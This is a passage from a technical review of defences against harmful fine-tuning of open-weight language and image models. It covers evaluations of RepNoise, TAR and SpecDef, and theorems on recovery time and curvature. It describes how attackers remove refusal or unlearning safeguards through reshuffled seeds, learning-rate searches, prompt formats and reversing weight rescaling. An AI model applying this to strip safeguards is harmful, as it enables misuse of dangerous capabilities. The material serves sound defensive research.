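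The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The code always presented the examples in the same order, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The original result fell within the range of the five runs, so it was genuine but came from a lucky ordering of the examples.

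The results for TAR were similar. Its developers had reported that two attacks on a model with blocked biosecurity knowledge failed completely, while a third raised the model's accuracy from about 25% to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each reached more than 60%, close to the original model's score. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) also found that the same attack on TAR can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another, although TAR did better than no safeguard.

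This kind of luck favours the attacker. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each run of the attack succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.2$, someone who tests it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five runs and an 89% chance in ten, and loses only the compute used on the runs that fail.

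Other ordinary changes also altered the results:

| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training software instead of the makers' own | Consistently about as harmful as the undefended model | Attacks more stable and more successful |
| Slightly different training schedule | – | An unreliable attack became reliable |
| Different prompt format, with no fine-tuning | – | Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% in the first published version |
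| Fine-tuning on harmless data only | Most of the harmful behaviour returned after 100 examples | Most of the blocked knowledge returned |

The last row suggests that both defences, like circuit breaking, had left the information in the model. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the attacker's first few updates unstable. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first gradients were very large, and the resulting updates may have damaged the model. Rescaling the toy generator's weight helped it resist attack in much the same way, by making the simulated attacker overshoot.

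The prompt format mattered because it changed how the model's answer was identified. The usual software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next output. With a chat format, the model instead wrote a full reply, and human readers or another language model identified the option it had chosen. A second version of TAR, published later, did not have this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

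TAR also damaged the model more than its developers' tests had shown. In the second version, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. Compliance with harmful requests on other subjects also increased, rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test.

Averaging results across attacks can hide how well the most effective one works. TAR's developers originally averaged the results of 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 were of the most effective kind. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be only about 31%.

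Qi and colleagues looked for the worst case, and accept that a defence may still hinder some attackers or stop honest users from removing a safeguard by accident. But they want claims about such defences to come with explicit limits, as safe manufacturers' claims do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### The revised claim for TAR

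In an earlier abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. They now write "hundreds of steps". In an appendix to the current version, they describe two errors. A dataset meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted to block, which left TAR vulnerable to a different prompt format. A software library also overrode their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence.

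After correcting both faults, they found that the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 updates in nearly all their attacks, whatever the order of the examples. At 1,000 updates, the outcome varied from run to run. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 updates, so their results don't contradict the revised claim. But resistance to 500 updates gives little protection against someone who can run 1,000 for a few dollars more.

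The appendix also has some evidence that favours the defenders. When one type of attack was added to the simulated ones, the accuracy it restored fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A learner can therefore repair a known weakness, but only before release. Simulating longer attacks also made the resistance last longer.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends this approach with a defence called PATCHER. Longer simulated attacks made the model more robust, but the gains shrank beyond a certain length. The paper attributes this to differences between the real attacker's data and the learner's, which make the simulated and real attacks diverge as they continue.

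Simulating attacks during training also takes a lot of compute. TAR's training against biosecurity attacks took 750 rounds, each with a simulated attack of 64 updates, for a total of 48,000 simulated updates. The resulting model fairly dependably resisted real attacks of 500 updates, but an attacker can double that length by running 500 more.

### Continuing the same attack

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker continues the same attack for longer, whereas Qi and colleagues changed the details of an attack. They applied six defences to each of four language models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). Three of the defences (Vaccine, VAA and a form of unlearning) are meant to place the model in a stable region, two (Booster and CTRAP) simulate an attack, and SDD ties progress towards harmful behaviour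 to general damage to the model.

They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of $6 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$ runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 updates. At 21 points during each run, they collected answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. They also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

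In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 but ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Because some increases were very small, comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative than counting runs. After three passes on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528.

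Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defences delay an attack instead of preventing it, and their results suggest that the delay was short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Such a short delay is a problem even for a learner who only wants to make restoration harder.

Some runs went better for the learner. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate:

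| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | not reported | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst, kept Zephyr's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all 21 points and at every learning rate. But the defense greatly reduced the model's ability. The undefended Zephyr had an ability score of 0.664, while the defended one started at 0.425. A longer attack might also have succeeded, because the test covered only three passes.

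VAA protected Qwen3 differently. Harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell back, while ability dropped to roughly the level of guessing, leaving the attacker with a poor model. CTRAP is meant to have this effect, but on Zephyr the attack removed only about an eighth of the model's ability and made it very harmful. On Llama-2 defended with Vaccine, the attack even improved general ability, perhaps by repairing some of the defence's damage.

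Each run in the experiment used a single random seed, and all of them used the same harmful dataset. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey, and these did not include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise. They built the defended models themselves and had to adapt the unlearning method from a different task, so better-tuned versions might last longer. On the other hand, they did not tailor the attack to any defence, which a real attacker could do.

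### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the most damaging attack on each model. It tested 21 language models against nine kinds of attack, most of which change the weights, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. It picked the combination that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on a general test by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could have selected models that comply with harmful requests but are too damaged to give useful answers.

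For every model, Hossain and colleagues found at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3 with different defences, whose makers had published the weights. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, the undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528. The two studies used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a fixed attack can understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

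However, a worst-case score doesn't measure how much computing an attack takes. An attacker who has to try 40 combinations uses about 40 times as much computing as one who succeeds on the first, so a defence that forces such a search is still useful. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the average over malicious attacks, as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. They tested refusals, so their results apply less directly to defences that aim to remove knowledge.

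### Measuring the whole course of an attack

A model that stays safe for 400 updates and then collapses is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up the same. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, give this example to explain why they measure models every 100 updates during an attack of 500. If $S(t)$ is the model's error rate on questions about dangerous biology after $t$ updates, and $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests, their score is

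$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

TRI stands for *tamper resistance integral*. The published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages, with the integral divided by the length $T$ of the attack. Suppose two models keep a general accuracy of 0.6 throughout, and their error rate on the dangerous questions drops from 0.75 to 0.3 when the defence fails. The model that fails after 400 updates scores 0.396, and the one that fails after 50 scores 0.207. A test run only at the end of the attack would rate them equally.

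Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with 0.358, though it had no special defence against fine-tuning. A version of Llama 3 defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. The 0.005 difference means little, because changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

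TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average error rate on dangerous questions was 0.917, but its average accuracy on the general tests was only 0.144. Guessing among four options would give an error rate of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.25. The TAR model did worse than guessing on both sets of questions, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer.

Whether TAR deserves last place depends on when its general ability disappeared. A learner who releases a broken model has failed. But if the model worked at release and the attack broke it, the attacker is left without a useful model, which is the purpose of self-destruction defences. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR models lose general ability under attack and argue that preserving it is the attacker's problem. The integral penalises both cases, so readers also need the separate safety and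 ability curves to distinguish them. Those curves sometimes recover after a fall, so the result can also depend on when the test stops.

### What a fair test should report

The recommendations in these studies overlap, and together they amount to the following list:

- The changes the attacker may make, the data they have and the computing they can use.
- Harmfulness and general ability at many points during the attack. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 for other kinds of attack, which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack does better.
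- The same attack on an undefended model, for comparison. For removed content, a model retrained without that content is a useful second comparison.
- Several runs with different random seeds, including the worst result for the learner as well as the average.
- A search over training settings, and attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.
- More than one measure of harmful ability, with different prompt formats and full written answers as well as multiple choice.
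- The defended model's abilities at release, including its answers to harmless questions close to the blocked subject.
- The total cost of the successful attack, counting the failed attempts that preceded it.

Repeating an attack a few times rules out very little. If an attack fails three times out of three, a success rate as high as 63% is still consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and that covers only one combination of settings.

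Testing on this scale takes a lot of computation. Zloczower and colleagues ran 96 attacks, including those on undefended models, and scored about two million answers. The search in *TamperBench* required 7,560 trials. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, but most developers have not published even a limited test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

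### Image and speech models

Almost all of this evidence concerns language models, but the defender is at the same disadvantage with any model whose weights are public. Random seeds and training settings also affect fine-tuning in image and speech models, so an image defence that has passed one fixed test deserves the same caution.

The effect may differ in size for image models. Image researchers have fewer tests of this kind, and some of their benchmarks address a different threat. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests erased models with text prompts, artificial words and altered starting noise, all of which leave the weights unchanged. The published tests of IMMA and Projected Gradient Unlearning used fine-tuning, but they don't show what a much longer attack would do.

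The GIFT experiment with Van Gogh's style followed an attack for longer, but the model ended up copying the attacker's pictures. Zloczower and colleagues gave their attacker 9,000 examples and scored harmfulness on new prompts, so copying could not explain the scores. Further training on thirty paintings may mostly produce better copies of them. A longer attack is therefore more likely to restore the ability to make new pictures if the attacker has many examples or the model has kept most of what it knew.

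None of these experiments attacked a speech model. An attacker with only a few minutes of a recorded voice might have the same difficulty with copying.

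## Whether any defence can carry a guarantee

A test covers only the attacks that somebody ran. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences checked by other teams withstood only several hundred updates. A proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried, if its assumptions hold for them. Some recent theorems about fine-tuning attacks favour the learner and others favour the attacker, but each covers a limited class of attacks or defences.

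### Recovery time and certificates

Recovery time, $\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A})$, counts the updates that one attack $\mathcal{A}$ needs to reach a loss of $\epsilon$. An attacker will prefer the fastest attack available, so Rosati and colleagues define the recovery time against a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks as the shortest one in the family. A *certificate* is a proved lower bound on it:

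$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}).$$

Here $\gamma(\theta)$ is some property of the released model, such as how much information it holds about the removed content, and $B$ converts that property into a number of updates. The bound must hold for every release and every attack dataset in a stated class. Any attack that starts above the threshold needs at least one update, so a certificate of one update is trivial. The definition also does not count work the attacker does before the first update, so a guarantee about computation would have to count that work separately.

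A certificate is easy to prove against a weak enough attacker. Suppose the loss is convex, the attacker uses gradient descent with a step size of at most $\eta$, and the gradient never exceeds $G$ in size. Each update then lowers the loss by at most $\eta G^2$, so

$$\tau^{\epsilon} \ge \frac{L(\theta_0) - \epsilon}{\eta G^2}.$$

In the toy generator from earlier, all outputs lie on a line at height $a = kb$, the learner releases $b = 0$, and the attacker minimises half the squared distance to a height of 5. The loss starts at 12.5, and the line reaches the target disc when the loss falls to 0.5. With $k^2 = 0.01$, the gradient is never larger than 0.5. For step sizes up to 0.1, the formula gives a certificate of 480 updates, and an attack with a step size of 0.1 takes 1,609. For step sizes up to 100, the certificate is less than one update, and an attacker who uses a step size of 100 succeeds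 in one. The learner could truthfully publish the figure of 480, but it would apply only to attackers whose step size is at most 0.1.

### Why curvature governs training speed

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. For one weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$, the curvature is $h$, and each gradient descent update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the best value $w^*$ by $1 - \eta h$. A step size of $1/h$ reaches the best value in one update, and a step size above $2/h$ makes training diverge. High curvature alone is therefore no obstacle to the attacker, who can use smaller steps.

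The difficulty comes from having high curvature in one direction and low curvature in another. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 1,000 and another has a curvature of 1. To keep the first from diverging, the attacker needs a step size below 0.002, but then each update removes less than 0.2% of the error in the second. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the *condition number* $\kappa$. With the best fixed step size, each update multiplies the error in both of these directions by

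$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

in size. Shrinking the error a thousandfold then takes 35 updates if $\kappa = 10$, and about 3,450 if $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

For a model with many weights, the curvatures come from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its singular values are the sizes of the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In a real network the Hessian changes during training, so its condition number at release doesn't determine how long the whole attack takes.

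### Immunization in a linear model

Zheng and colleagues, in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number to define what it means for a model to be immunized. In their setting, the learner releases a matrix $\theta$ that turns inputs into features. The attacker leaves $\theta$ fixed and trains a linear layer on the features, using gradient descent and a squared loss. If the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful inputs and $K_H = X_H^\top X_H$, the attacker's Hessian is $\theta^\top K_H \theta$, up to a constant factor. The matrix $K_P$ is the same thing for the ordinary task. The model is immunized if

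$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_H \theta) \gg \kappa(K_H), \qquad \kappa(\theta^\top K_P \theta) \le \kappa(K_P),$$

and it still performs well on the ordinary task. An invertible $\theta$ satisfies the last condition automatically, because the final layer can compensate for it.

Their main result for linear models is a formula for the attacker's curvatures. Let $\sigma_i$ and $u_i$ be the singular values and left singular vectors of $\theta$, and let $\gamma_j$ and $q_j$ be the singular values and vectors of $K_H$. The curvatures are

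$$\sigma_i^2 \sum_j (u_i^\top q_j)^2\, \gamma_j.$$

The learner controls how strongly $\theta$ stretches each direction, and the effect on the attacker depends on how much the harmful data vary in that direction. Zheng and colleagues call the resulting curvatures along $\theta$'s own directions the singular values of the Hessian. That is true if the directions $u_i$ match the directions $q_j$, but not in general.

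Take inputs with two coordinates, and let

$$K_P = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner has shrunk the first coordinate by a factor of ten. The condition number of the ordinary task falls from 100 to 1, and that of the harmful task rises from 2 to 50. Reducing the error a thousandfold now takes one update instead of 346 on the ordinary task, and 173 instead of 7 on the harmful one.

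Zheng and colleagues write that no $\theta$ can achieve both aims if the main directions of the two datasets line up in order of size. This is too strong, since the directions in the example line up this way and $\theta$ still meets their definition. Immunization is impossible if $K_H$ is a multiple of $K_P$, because every $\theta$ then gives the two tasks the same condition number.

To find a suitable $\theta$, they add two penalties to the learner's training, one to raise the harmful task's condition number and one to lower the ordinary task's. They prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough update on either penalty alone moves its condition number in the intended direction. This guarantee is about the learner's training. Their analysis considers an attacker who trains only the last layer with plain gradient descent. In the example, an attacker who first rescales the features needs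 just seven updates again. They also report success with deep image classifiers, to which the linear theory doesn't apply.

### Raising the curvature of a large network

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, extend the idea to deep networks. They consider three ways to slow an attack. A defender could look for weights from which gradient descent gets stuck, but such weights seem to be rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the updates. The defender could instead move the weights far from any that produce the harmful content, but a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. The remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

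Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impractical, so they relate it to the weight matrices. In a chain of three single weights, $f(x) = w_3 w_2 w_1 x$, the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to $w_3$ and $w_1$ is $w_2 x$. A large middle weight therefore produces a large second derivative. For a deep network, they assume that some block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$, in which $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the rest of the network. They prove that

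$$\sigma_1(\nabla^2 L) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2$$

for any choice of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The symbol $\sigma_r$ means the $r$-th largest singular value, and the cosines measure how well the main directions of neighbouring matrices overlap. If they overlap, the learner can raise the largest curvature as far as they like by enlarging one singular value of $B$. If a cosine is zero, the bound is zero too.

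SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model's scores on general tests changed by about one point at most. Fine-tuning becomes unstable unless the attacker uses very small steps. Computers store weights with limited precision, so updates below a certain size have no effect. A large enough $\alpha$ is meant to make every step size either too large for stable training or too small to change anything.

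This theory does not guarantee that a defence will hold. The standard formulas that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use give a number of updates that is always enough to reach a solution. This number grows with the largest curvature, but an attacker may need far fewer updates. Matching lower bounds exist for gradient methods on convex losses, but they show only that some loss function is that hard to minimise, and the attacker's may be easier.

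### What the experiments found

The most relevant experiment for image models used Stable Diffusion. The researchers erased nudity with Gandikota and colleagues' method, fine-tuned the model to bring it back, and ran a detector on 205 pictures:

| Model | Nudity detections | Pictures with nudity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 346 | 205 |
| After erasure | 59 | 32 |
| After erasure and fine-tuning | 311 | 119 |
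| The same attack on a model with IMMA | 128 | 62 |
| The same attack on a model with SpecDef | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the three attacked models are averages over three runs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count the collapse of the model as a success for the defence, so SpecDef's zero does not mean that the fine-tuned model still drew good pictures without nudity. They also acknowledge that SpecDef blocks training on all data, so the model may also collapse when an honest user fine-tunes it on pictures of their own dog.

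They also attacked language models with ten earlier defences, including TAR, RepNoise and the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, at different learning rates, and all ten failed. TAR looked strong at the lowest rate, where the model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions was 30.7% after 510 updates, but at the highest rate accuracy passed 60% after about 66 updates. The other defended models took between 20 and 126 updates to pass 60% at that rate, compared with 10 for an undefended model.

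A weak version of SpecDef can help the attacker. Without it, a language model with 20 billion weights took 580 updates at one learning rate to reach the attacker's target score of 60%. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the model reached an average of 67% in about 16 updates, although training diverged in at least one run. The larger gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the model collapsed in every run at the same learning rate. The defender therefore has to choose $\alpha$ by running attacks, which brings back the problem that a real attacker may try a different one.

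### The limit theorem

Some defences slow training by giving weight matrices very large singular values while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo any defence of this kind with overhead linear in model size.

The proof assumes a feed-forward network, and the researchers extend it to other common designs under further technical conditions. To show that the class is broad, they prove that curvature can be raised without limit only through the weight matrices. This result assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components, such as its activation functions, do not magnify signals much. They argue that standard networks meet these conditions.

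In a test on a language model with 360 million weights, undoing SpecDef made the model roughly four times larger with $\alpha = 100{,}000$ and ten times larger with $\alpha = 10$ million. In the slowest case, each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The learner's hundredfold increase in $\alpha$ therefore increased the attacker's model size and update time by much less. Honest users also have to run a larger model, since applying SpecDef to every layer had already more than doubled its size.

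The proof shows that high curvature cannot provide lasting security. The researchers conclude more broadly that the theorem applies to any method that protects open weights by maximising training time, but their case against the other two ways of slowing an attack rests on evidence that bad starting points are rare and that earlier attempts failed, not on a proof. A defence that combined several mechanisms, or forced the attacker to collect more data, could fall outside the theorem.

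### Removing all the information

A certificate could instead depend on how much the released model reveals about the removed content. Rosati and colleagues measure this by *mutual information*, which is the amount one random quantity reveals about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. They consider the mutual information between the weights and a set of harmful examples for filtering, and between the model's internal representation of an input and the correct answer for unlearning.

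An attacker can restore a harmful task in one update even when the model's output contains no information about the answer and its weights contain none about the harmful examples. Suppose the input $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the harmful task is to output $X$. The model computes $aX$, and the learner releases it with $a = 0$, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. If the learner obtained this model without using the harmful examples, the weights contain no information about those examples either. The attacker's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$, so one update with a step size of 1 gives $a = 1$ and a loss of zero.

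A certificate based only on mutual information must guarantee the same minimum number of fine-tuning updates before recovery for every release with zero mutual information. In the example, gradient descent restores the removed content of one such release in a single update, so the guaranteed minimum cannot exceed one. This limit holds for any family of attacks that includes the gradient descent in the example.

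Zero information does not guarantee fast recovery either. Suppose the model computes $abX$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. Releasing $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$ makes every output zero, so the information is zero in both cases. From $(0, 1)$, one update with a step size of 1 restores the task. From $(0, 0)$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never restores it.

The order of training can also matter more than the information that remains. Consider a model with a single weight $\theta$ that outputs $\theta$ and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. It starts at zero and trains on one harmful example, whose label $Y$ is either $-1$ or $1$, and on many harmless ones with a label of zero. With a training step size of $\eta$ and $m$ harmless examples after the harmful one, the released weight is

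$$\theta = cY, \qquad c = \eta(1 - \eta)^m.$$

However small $c$ becomes, the sign of the weight still reveals the label, so the model has kept all the information about it. An attacker who fine-tunes on the harmful example with a step size of $\gamma$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \gamma$ at each update. The recovery time is therefore

$$\tau^{\epsilon} = \left\lceil \frac{\log\!\big((1 - c)^2 / 2\epsilon\big)}{-2\log(1 - \gamma)} \right\rceil.$$

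Let both step sizes be 0.1 and the threshold $\epsilon$ be 0.01. If the harmful example came last in training, $c = 0.1$, the loss at release is 0.405, and recovery takes 18 updates. If the model never saw the example, the weight is zero, the loss is 0.5, and recovery takes 19 updates. The difference is the one update that the learner already made during training in the first case. Recovery also takes 19 updates if six or more harmless examples followed the harmful one, even though the label can still be read exactly from the weight.

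Rosati and colleagues similarly found that a small language model's speed at relearning a task could change even when the information in the model did not. In one run, a model that had unlearned the task relearned it in 280 updates. After they rewrote its weights without changing any of its outputs or internal representations, the same attack took 25 updates. Their retest of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model relied on the same kind of rewriting.

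They also prove an upper limit on recovery time under certain conditions. Roughly, if changing the weights always has a large enough effect on the remaining errors, the loss must shrink by a fixed factor at every update, so the attack is guaranteed to succeed by a certain time. A certificate for the learner would instead have to show that no allowed attack can progress faster than a certain rate at any point on its path.

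### Blocking the harmful directions

Some defences try to identify and block the weight changes that restore harmful behaviour. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that a large model offers too many other ways to reach the same behaviour. They consider a fine-tuning service, where the provider runs the training and could enforce such a restriction.

If a provider blocks $m$ of $d$ directions, a randomly chosen direction loses on average a share $m/d$ of its squared length. Blocking a thousand directions in a model with eight billion weights would remove about one part in eight million. The provider can block the directions that matter most at the start, but the gradient changes during training and can shift to directions that aren't blocked.

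To test how common harmful directions are, Lu and colleagues restricted the attacker to small, randomly chosen subspaces of the possible weight changes. Training restored the harmful behaviour every time. This shows that a random subspace of that size is enough, but it is weaker evidence about single directions, because each subspace still had as many free parameters as the weight matrix had rows or columns, thousands in a model of this size. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the result somewhat when they call it decisive on the grounds that random choices would almost always miss rare directions.

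Limiting how far the weights may move also failed in tests. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the weights stayed at a distance of about 0.9 from the originals, less than half as far as ordinary fine-tuning moves them. Limiting changes to the internal activations failed in much the same way. A certificate based on a few blocked directions or a maximum distance would therefore also need a proof that every permitted model is safe.

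Their own defence restricts the last internal state, from which the model computes the probability of each next fragment of text. The provider stores the original model's states $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for a few dangerous prompts, called *anchors*, on which the model refuses. During fine-tuning, it minimises

$$L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \|h_\theta(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2,$$

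where $K$ is the number of anchors. If the final state for a prompt stays the same and the last layer is frozen, the probabilities of the next fragment must stay the same too. In tests with 10% harmful training data, the model gave harmful answers to 5.7% of dangerous prompts on average, compared with 70.7% without a defence. Applying the same restriction two layers earlier left the rate at 55.9%, because the remaining layers could still change the answer.

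The mathematical guarantee covers only the anchor prompts, and only if training keeps their states exactly in place. Lu and colleagues explain the protection on other dangerous prompts by showing that their final states lie close to the anchor's, but they only observed this in the models they tested. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the extra term out of the loss, so the defence gives no protection after an open release.

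### Making every update more expensive

The total effort of an attack is the number of updates multiplied by the effort per update. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that raises the effort per update. It replaces each of a language model's feed-forward blocks with a deep stack of thin layers, trained to compute nearly the same function with about as many weights. Running the model requires only the latest layer's result, so the computer can discard earlier ones. Training normally has to store them to compute the gradient, and the memory this takes grows with the number of layers.

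They first define what a lock should achieve. If $C(f \to p)$ is the cheapest way to bring the unlocked model $f$ to a performance of $p$ on some new task, and $g$ is the locked model, they want

$$C(g \to p) \ge m\, C(f \to p)$$

for some factor $m > 1$, and for every task and every $p$. The minimum is over every strategy that the attacker can afford, including the cost of searching for good settings. The attacker knows how the defence works but cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch or from the locked model's outputs. This is closer to a useful guarantee than a count of updates, because it is in GPU-hours and includes failed attempts.

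Sakamoto and colleagues do not prove that their defence meets this definition. Their one theorem about the resources an attack needs covers an attacker who fine-tunes in the ordinary way and keeps every intermediate result in memory. It gives a factor $m$ of at least a constant times $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ is the width of the thin layers. It also assumes that the locked model needs no more training data than the original, that speed depends on how many examples fit into memory at once, and that these blocks take up most of the memory. The theorem does not cover an attacker who uses the standard technique of recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

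The evidence on stronger attackers comes from experiments on a small language model. The unlocked model reached the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. The researchers estimate that the locked model takes at least 6.4 times as much computing when the extra recomputation is included. The measured ratio in GPU-hours was 109, but they say this overstates the difference because their software for the locked model was slow. The main test trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to restore removed content.

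An attacker can also convert the locked blocks back. Sakamoto and colleagues report that this takes about as much work as locking them did, and that the attacker needs data similar to the provider's to do it efficiently. But only one attacker has to do it, since the unlocked weights can then be shared. The lock also slows harmless fine-tuning and makes the model somewhat less capable. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 40.3% to 36.8%.

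They chose this approach because they doubt that learners can lock a model by adjusting its existing weights. Known ways to rewrite weights without changing the outputs are simple enough for an informed attacker to reverse. A learner could search for more complicated ones by gradient descent, but it would be using optimization to find weights that resist optimization. In an experiment with a digit classifier, gradient descent failed to find weights that preserved the outputs but were either far from the original or had high curvature, although such weights exist. This supports their doubt but does not prove it, because the experiment tried only two measures of difficulty on one small network.

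### How the theorems compare with the conjecture

The later results are more precise about defences and costs than Kong and Chaudhuri's conjecture, but they cover much less:

| Result | Attacker | Defence | Cost measured | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and Chaudhuri's conjecture | Fine-tunes on examples of the target set | Any | None stated | Nothing yet, as it has no proof |
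| Condition-number result | Trains one linear layer by gradient descent | A linear map from inputs to features | Updates | The learner can slow some attacks |
| Limit theorem | Knows the defence and can change the network | High curvature through the weight matrices | Model size | The attacker can undo the defence |
| Information theorem | Any family that includes the gradient descent in the example | Any judged only by mutual information | Updates | No useful certificate follows from zero information |
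| Low-rank locking bound | Fine-tunes in the ordinary way | Deep stacks of thin layers | GPU-hours | The attack costs more by a factor of order $d/r$ |

The limit theorem comes closest to the conjecture, because it shows that the attacker wins against every defence in a class. The information theorem, which is about proofs of safety, shows that some models with no information are easy to attack. It leaves open whether others are hard to attack for a different reason.

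On the stronger reading of the conjecture, every useful release has some attack that takes few resources. Disproving this would require a learner that produces a useful model and a certificate that every attack needs nearly as many resources as training from scratch. None of the theorems provides such a certificate or shows that one cannot exist.

All these results also take the attacker's dataset as given. They concern the number of updates, the memory or the computing time an attack needs, so they don't cover an attacker who has too few recordings of a celebrity's voice. A guarantee for that case would have to bound the number of examples an attacker needs, whatever training method they use.

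Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking beyond training methods for protection against determined attackers, to options such as hardware that can prove which software it is running and encryption that lets people compute a model's output without seeing everything inside it. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can freely change the weights, so such methods would have to prevent that.
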